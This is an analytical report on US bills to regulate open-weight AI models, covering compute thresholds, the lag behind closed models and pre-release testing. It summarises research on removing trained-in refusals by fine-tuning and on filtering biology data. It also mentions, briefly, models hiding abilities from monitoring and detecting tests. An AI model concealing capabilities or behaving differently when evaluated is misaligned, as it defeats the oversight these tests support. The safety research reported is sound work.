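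Access alone doesn't let anyone stop the release, but it would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act for small developers. An official who received the example model on 17 October would have more than six weeks to gather evidence and obtain an order from the Secretary or a judge while the weights were still private. Together, access and the power to block a release would come close to the 2024 bill's 90-day review, with about half the delay and a clearer rule about waiting.

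Harmless models would have to wait too. That would be a modest burden if the definition covered only a few models a year, but Warner's July definition has no numerical threshold, so nobody could be sure how many it would cover.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

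No developer can shut down a model whose weights other people hold, so a bill requiring every developer to keep a working off switch would ban open release for the models it covered. The text avoids this, apparently because its drafters were thinking about hosted services.

The bill covers AI systems whose computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The example model would probably be covered. If a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, then 2×10^26 operations take about 139 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million. Faster chips would reduce the cost, but it would have to fall by nearly two-thirds to get under the threshold.

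But the duties apply only to a company that operates such a system, offers it through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up that posts weights for free download meets neither of the last two conditions. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

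A cloud company that earned $500 million from running the same open model would have to be able to shut down its copy, even if it had no part in training the model. Neither of the Senate bills from 2024 and 2025 would have placed a duty on a company that only ran an unmodified model. The shutdown requirement would help if the example model caused harm through a popular service, but it would not affect someone running the model at home.

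The Secretary would have to update these definitions by regulation within 90 days and then every year, taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". A Secretary might use that power to exempt open models explicitly, or to extend the duties to developers who publish weights. Those developers could never comply, so extending the duties to them would stop them from publishing. Nothing in the bill indicates which outcome Congress would prefer, so the choice would be left to the Secretary.

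The shutdown power comes too late for open weights. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. An incident can occur without injury, such as when a model hides its abilities from a monitoring system. But a test result showing that the example model could help with a pathogen would not count, because the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing.

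### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and part of it to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of his package could come together for a floor vote in December.

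By then Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that he had not signed on to her changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require developers to delay publishing weights or to show them to the government first.

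On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators negotiating a bill might introduce it as early as the following week. On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework in October. Like the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, it was an outline, so its effect on open weights would depend on the bill that followed.

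Anthropic's draft still needed a member of Congress to introduce it. The AI Kill Switch Act already had sponsors from both parties, and in November Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, whose members plan to help write AI bills. His bill and the FRONTIER Act will both expire in January 2027, and any new versions will go to a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

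## Which open-weight models the 10^26 threshold would have covered

The threshold would probably have covered none of the leading open-weight models. Both Senate bills would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the FRONTIER Act would, and no major open-weight model with reliable public figures has reached half of that. The example model, at 2×10^26 operations, uses much more training compute than any model that open developers are known to have published.

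### Six operations per parameter per token

Anyone can estimate a model's training computation from two numbers that developers often publish, the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. The usual formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations, and then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, estimated computation this way. It ignored attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with each other, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total.

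Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many separate parts for any one token. The unused parts add nothing to the computation for that token, so *UberWeb* (2026), which calculates the figure for a range of open models, counts only the active parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8×10^25 operations, which is 38% of the threshold. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for this model, which allows a rough check. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the total is 4.4×10^25, close to the first estimate.

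DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has more parameters but needed far less computation. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

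### The leading open models of 2026

DeepSeek's next generation is bigger but still well short of the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to 9.7×10^24 operations, just under a tenth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, a model of that size would need about 340 trillion tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek used. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, also has 49 billion active parameters, so it would need the same number of tokens.

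Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is the most likely of the Chinese models to come near the threshold. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest open-weight release so far, at 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts its active parameters at 104.2 billion, more than twice V4-Pro's, but does not give the number of training tokens. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If Moonshot used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did, training took about 2.1×10^25 operations, or about a fifth of the threshold.

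There seems to be no public estimate as firm as these for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, or for the newest open models from Nvidia and Meta. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, took 4.4×10^24 operations, so GLM-5.3 would have needed more than twenty times as much compute to cross the threshold. A model with 200 billion active parameters would need to train on 83 trillion tokens to cross it.

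A Chinese developer would struggle to train an open model past 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an analyst who says the laboratories "talk about it all the time". Nvidia and Meta have no such shortage, so if an open model has crossed 10^26 without anyone outside noticing, one of them probably made it.

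### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, but leaves out everything after it. This omission made little difference in 2023. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which used the same formula, left out fine-tuning because it was a small fraction of the total.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, has changed that. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that training after the first stage took 10 to 20% of a model's computation, and many observers expected the share to grow. Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3 and combined their skills in one model. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model could practise and take tests.

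The formula also omits the computation used to generate synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from a different developer, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Other models had generated about 10 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the models that generated them had 100 billion active parameters, the synthetic text took about 2×10^24 operations. The formula gives 4.2×10^24 for training the family's 32-billion-parameter model, so including the synthetic text would increase that total by almost half. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count all the operations used for the synthetic text toward each of the four models or divide them among the four.

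Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail halfway and restart, and about experiments that produce no improvement. They think these questions can be answered, but that a law has to answer them precisely while the methods keep changing, and that developers would have a reason to choose whichever count keeps them under the threshold.

For the models of 2026, though, these omissions probably don't change whether the threshold would have covered them. If later training took 20% of V4-Pro's total compute, that total would be about 1.2×10^25. V4-Pro would reach the threshold only if the compute the formula leaves out were more than nine times the compute used in pre-training.

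Other developers can also add to a model's training computation after its release. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and a Moonshot post reproduced by Willison credits Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training". Under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, which adds later training to the original, Cursor could have used sixteen times as much computation as Moonshot without reaching the 10^26 threshold.

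### Four to seven months behind

A threshold that misses every open model leaves out models that are only months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two Chinese open models, V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed ones. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the two open models trailed by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

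The institute gave the models a set of short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. There were 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The attack on the main simulated network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

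V4-Pro did worse on that network than the headline suggests. It fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. However, AISI thought its set-up slightly underestimated open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated networks had no defenders fighting back. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the result is not direct evidence about biology.

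The gap in general capability is similar. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind, and his median guess was six.

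These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. That is still a short time for hospitals or power companies to prepare for a capability that anyone will be able to download.

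Epoch AI's scores are most revealing beside its estimates of computation:

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 5.0×10^26 | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.6×10^25 | 66% | 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 3.3×10^25 | 33% | 142 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (OpenAI) | Closed | 2.1×10^25 | 21% | 126 |
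| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | 5.8×10^24 | 6% | 148 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.9×10^24 | 5% | 141 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (Alibaba) | Open | 4.8×10^24 | 5% | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2×10^24 | 4% | 146 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly an eightieth of the computation. Both Senate bills would have covered Grok 4 but not K2.5. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but an error large enough to close the gap is very unlikely. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, may also have fallen below the threshold.

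### How a fixed threshold ages

This is partly because developers keep learning to train models with less computation. MIRI's comments on the 2024 framework cited research in which the computation needed for a given level of capability halved about every eight months. V4-Pro came out in April 2026, two years after the framework, enough time for three halvings at that rate. Its 9.7×10^24 operations would then be equivalent to about 7.8×10^25 in 2024. K3 came out three months later. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, its training was equivalent to about 2×10^26 operations using the methods of April 2024, the same as the example model's.

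The eight-month figure is an average over past research, and progress may not continue at that pace, but Moonshot's claim about K3 fits it fairly well. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company credits K3's design with 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computation. K3's predecessor, K2, came out a year earlier, and halving every eight months would give a factor of 2.8 over a year. This is mild support for the figure, since companies tend to announce flattering numbers.

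A shortage of compute has encouraged the trend. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had turned to research and efficiency instead, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Export controls may therefore have helped keep Chinese open models below the Senate bills' threshold without limiting their capabilities to the same degree.

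Distillation weakens the link further, because a developer can get some of the benefit of a large training run that someone else paid for. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled". A law could also count the teacher model's computation, but chatbots' answers are now all over the internet and almost every new model is trained on some of them, so the law would cover a small model built by a student as well as K3.

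Users also add computation when they run a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which performed better the longer it worked on a question, and the smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold but could still beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. With open weights, the user decides how long the model works, and a count of training operations cannot include this added computation.

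The threshold might still cover open models eventually. Moonshot argues in its technical report that open developers have neglected pre-training and need to catch up. Active parameters rose from 32 billion in *Kimi K2* (2025) to 104 billion in K3. If they grew by the same factor again, a model trained on about 49 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. By then, if efficiency keeps improving, a much smaller model will be able to do what K3 does now and will still fall below the threshold.

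### Letting officials change the number

The Senate bills provided for some of this. The 2024 bill called for recommendations every two years and the 2025 bill for proposals from the Secretary of Energy, but under both, only Congress could change the threshold. At the rate MIRI cited, a recommendation could be well out of date before a committee took it up. The FRONTIER Act lets its Under Secretary change the threshold without Congress, but only by raising it, which helps developers but can't extend coverage to efficient open models below it.

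An official with full power to lower the threshold could set it at 10^25, which would cover Llama 3.1 405B and almost certainly K3. V4-Pro's pre-training compute falls 3% short of that, so whether the rule covered it would depend on how the law counted reinforcement learning. Small developers would mostly fall outside the rule, since a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 an hour for each chip.

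No compute threshold separates the most capable open models from the small ones that NTIA wanted to encourage. To cover Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2, the threshold would have to fall to a few times 10^24, which is about as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model used. A threshold of 10^24 would also cover Trinity Large, which *UberWeb* puts at 1.3×10^24, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, at 1.7×10^24, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. A training run of that size costs well under $3 million, which a university consortium or a young start-up might be able to afford. A 90-day wait or a fine of $1 million a day would be a serious problem for either.

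### Testing for the capability itself

Warner's July 2026 bill has a capability trigger, which is based directly on the abilities that worry people. It would cover a dangerous open model however little computation its developer had used, but not a large weather-forecasting model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, developers have a reason not to test for one. They add that many of the relevant properties are poorly understood, and that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. A law could address the first objection by requiring the test from everyone above some modest size and reserving the heavier duties for models found to have dangerous abilities, but small open developers above that size would then have to test too.

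That burden depends on the risk being tested. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated networks cost $1.19 for V4-Pro and $46 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. A start-up could afford many attempts if the government supplied the test. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory takes people, equipment and weeks of work, which a small developer could not pay for out of a $2 million training budget. Unless the government did that testing itself, a capability trigger for biological weapons would probably lead small developers to publish less.

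### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large companies regardless of what they release. Their sample text would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that a company's spending changes more slowly than its methods and is easier for legislators to follow. Small developers would be exempt, which would also let the government's few experts focus on firms at the frontier. If a company split itself into subsidiaries to stay under the limit, courts could treat them as one, as they do in banking and labour law.

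For open weights, regulating companies directly has one advantage over a compute threshold, since it can reach a big company's smaller models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5% of the threshold's computation, so neither Senate bill would have covered it, but a law aimed at OpenAI itself could. The same would be true of a modest open model from Meta or Nvidia.

A spending threshold could miss a developer with little money and a capable model. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes Moonshot as a start-up with roughly 300 employees. An American company of that size might spend less than $1 billion a year and publish weights a few months behind the frontier without facing a testing requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers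 would not be enough, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for smaller ones. They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

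## What a test before release can show about weights that users can alter

Someone has to test the models a law covers, whether it selects them by compute, capability or developer size. Both of the Romney group's proposals made the result depend on whether the model had sufficient safeguards. A tester can check a hosted model's safeguards by attacking the service that customers will use, but users can change an open-weight model after the test.

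### Safeguards that users can remove

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running a model can switch off the filters its developer publishes with the weights. Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the weights. Even so, users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

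Researchers trying to make refusals more durable often report that a new defence withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other people attacked such defences, the best that Casper and colleagues knew of lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This difference is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run the test.

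Testers hardly needed to remove safeguards from some recent open models. CAISI (2026) called the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 mixed and found that they let the model help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 together, and its safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI described its tests of recent open models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

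A test of these models as released would therefore have come close to measuring what users get, at least for cyberattacks. The same test would be much more misleading for a model from a careful developer, because its thorough refusals would hide most of what it can do once someone removes them.

Scores that compare open and closed models also may not reflect how much help users can get from each. CAISI gave K3 a score of 32% on a test of exploit development, well behind the best American models. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that the testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions the public uses, so the scores compare the models' underlying abilities. Someone with K3's weights can use all the ability the test measured, while an ordinary customer of an American company may get much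 less help than its model's score suggests.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure what users could turn them into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier open releases for reporting only how often the released version refused unsafe requests. They considered an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but could not train one like it from scratch. They then carried out such an attack on the larger gpt-oss model.

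The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and kept its other abilities. Next, they made one version as good at biology as they could, with a web browser to help, and another that specialised in hacking.

One of the biology tests required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored higher than the researchers' estimate for human experts, which was about 20%. A reviewer who tested only the released model would not have learned that altering its weights could raise its score above that estimate.

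The altered model was less impressive on other tests, and it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about even with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing.

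Training for cyberattacks on 264 practice challenges made little difference. The improvement on harder challenges was within the margin of error, and in the simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not advance the frontier much, and OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, and SecureBio provided only a partial check. The researchers also listed reasons why a real attacker might do better, including their own small training sets and simple tools. But they had not retrained the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those and overstated what gpt-oss added.

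Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Few developers could repeat it in full, because it required a large budget and a leading laboratory's training system.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats, using either a list of keywords alone or the list followed by a small AI classifier. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

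The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge. On one form of a test about biological threats, they did no better than guessing. The researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. Training on unrelated text quickly undid a rival defence but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

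That is a real advance over refusals, but the attack it withstood was cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues thought good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. Their own data came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But only one person has to pay for this. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) pointed out that someone who removes a model's safeguards can give the altered version to everyone else.

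Filtering also failed to stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the summary of a scientific paper. A second defence, added after training, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a model that depends on searching may add little, because a person could do the same search. That is a fair point about simple facts, but it is less reassuring if the model can also explain a paper to someone who would not have understood it.

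Nobody knows how well the method works at the scale of the example model. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, training each of these models took about 2.3×10^22 operations, and the example model took nearly nine thousand times as many. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about facts, so they didn't measure how well a model could help someone through a failed experiment.

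OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving the text on a subject probably leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of it. Filtering is even harder to apply to cyberattacks, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to defend a network as to attack one.

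A reviewer therefore can't conclude much from a developer's claim that it filtered its data until someone tests the trained model. If the example model's developer removed the virology papers and trained the model again, the reviewer would have to test the new model by trying to put the knowledge back.

### What a release adds

Even a reviewer who knows exactly what the altered model can do has to check how much of that help is already available elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that from closed models, web search and other existing technology. The 2024 bill's baseline risk is a version of this idea, though it excluded other models above the threshold.

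Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for measuring the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gives the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger.

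Biology was one of their examples. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and two early studies had found that the models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack. But the method does not always support openness, and they found considerable marginal risk from open image generators, which people had already used to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. They judged the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws automatically to be low at the time.

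NTIA took the same approach in its report that July, after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it advised against restricting the weights of systems available at the time. It recommended that the government collect evidence, with compulsory audits and disclosures if appropriate, and then set benchmarks and thresholds for action. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models.

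This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. But NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger might appear only after developers had built or released the models that caused it. Its best answer was to monitor closed models and measure how long open ones took to catch up. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, officials would know roughly when to expect it in an open model. But if the lag were only a few months, they would have to write the rules before the warning came. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a good example of such monitoring, on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model became available to download.

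Judging each release by what it adds is also a problem if, as Wallace and colleagues warned, a series of open releases gradually reaches a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and that a regulator allows any open model that adds no more than five successes to the best one already available. If eight developers in turn each publish a model that adds four, all of them comply with the rule, but 42 of the 100 novices can then do the task.

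A regulator could stop this by comparing every model with what people could do on a fixed date. It would then have to reject the ninth model even if that model added nothing to the eighth. Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework could not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the marginal risk against the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

A comparison made on the day of release also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further and recommends setting triggers for new evaluations. Their results could at least inform decisions about the next model.

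### A trial in a real laboratory

Most of these tests measure what a model can write, but the danger depends on what a person can do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

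The participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though that difference was not quite statistically significant either. Its members also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely,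 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but so few people in either group finished that it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

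The trial is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that open model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after the trial had ended. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable in general than those the participants used, but it may not be better at teaching laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case. Newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which gave the participants particular trouble, and people may get better at using AI. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

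No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public, and a regulator could not easily order one for each release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the paper came out almost six months after that work ended. The 2024 bill's 90-day review would have left little time to recruit people or analyse the results, and Warner's 45 days would not have covered the laboratory work. A reviewer would have to rely mostly on faster tests, with occasional trials to check how well those tests predict what people can do.

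### Two ways to score the example model

Before approving an open release, a reviewer would need to know how much the model helps after a capable user has altered it. The reviewer would have to set a budget for the imagined attacker, remove the refusals, try to restore any knowledge the developer filtered out, and give the model a search engine and the relevant papers. The reviewer would also have to alter the rival open models in the same way, which OpenAI did not do. The reviewer should allow for later improvements too, since people will keep finding better ways to use the same weights. The test may still underestimate the model's abilities, because advanced models can increasingly detect tests.

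The reviewer then needs a rule for turning the results into a decision. In the imagined test used earlier for the 2024 bill, each group has 100 people. Ten succeed with textbooks and the internet, 35 with a good open model that is already online, and 40 with the example model after the reviewer has removed its refusals.

One rule could forbid any open model that adds more than ten successes per 100 people to the best open model available. The example model adds five, so its developer could publish it. Another rule could forbid any open model with which more than 25 people in 100 succeed, and the example model would have to stay private. Both rules are defensible. The first avoids banning a model when people can already get most of its help for free. The second prevents many small increases from adding up to a large one. It also keeps the public from getting another model with a dangerous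 ability if the earlier one proves hard to use or disappears from the main hosting sites.

The second rule is also easier to apply. With 100 people in a group, chance alone could move the figure of 40 up or down by about ten, so the true number is very probably above 25. But the difference between 35 and 40 has a margin of error of about 13 either way, so the example model might add 18 successes, or it might be worse than the model already online. The reviewer would need a much larger test to tell whether it had passed the first rule.

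If a test gave an uncertain result, whether the developer could publish the weights would depend on who had to prove the case. The developer would have had to keep them private under the licensing framework of April 2024, but could have published them under the bill of that December.

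## Why none of the proposals reached a floor vote

The Senate had no licensing bill to vote on because neither framework became one. The two bills went to the Commerce Committee on the day they were introduced, and neither appears to have had a hearing or a markup. The U.S. Senate record of S. 5616, the Romney group's bill, lists only its introduction and referral. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page on the American Institute of Physics' policy site, lists only the introduction.

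S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is still pending. Marsha Blackburn cosponsored it in March 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as a subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get it considered. But in June she was still the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to LegisLetter, and the bill had not advanced. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, left the bill out of its section on frontier models, which covered the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and several newer plans.

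Three other bills in the same committee make a useful comparison, because none of them would have required a licence to release a model:

| Proposal | Published or introduced | Furthest formal step |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | September 2023 | None |
| Romney group's framework | April 2024 | None, but it led to S. 5616 |
| S. 5616 (Romney group) | 19 December 2024 | Referred to committee |
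| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | 29 September 2025 | Referred to committee |
| S. 3312 (Thune–Klobuchar, uses of AI) | 15 November 2023 | Reported to the Senate, 18 December 2024 |
| S. 4178 (Cantwell, voluntary standards) | April 2024 | Approved by committee, 31 July 2024 |
| S. 2750 (Cruz, SANDBOX Act) | 10 September 2025 | Referred to committee |

### What the calendar explains

S. 5616 was introduced fifteen days before the Congress ended, with Christmas in between, and its lead sponsor was about to retire. A bill on a contested subject has little chance of passing in that time, so its failure is very weak evidence of what senators thought of it.

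The calendar doesn't explain what happened before and after those fifteen days. The Romney group's comment period closed in May 2024, but the group didn't introduce its bill for another seven months. In January 2025 four of the bill's five sponsors were still in the Senate, and one of them, Jerry Moran, sat on the Commerce Committee as a member of the new Republican majority. They could have reintroduced the text that month but appear not to have done so. When Sam Altman and other executives came before the committee in May, Moran asked about data privacy and federal spending on cybersecurity.

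Hawley and Blumenthal never produced a licensing bill, although they had plenty of time after September 2023 and Blumenthal chaired a subcommittee that could hold hearings on one. The most likely reason is that their outline had left the hardest questions open, such as which models needed a licence and what would count as failing, and every answer would have lost them some support. Neither senator is known to have said so publicly.

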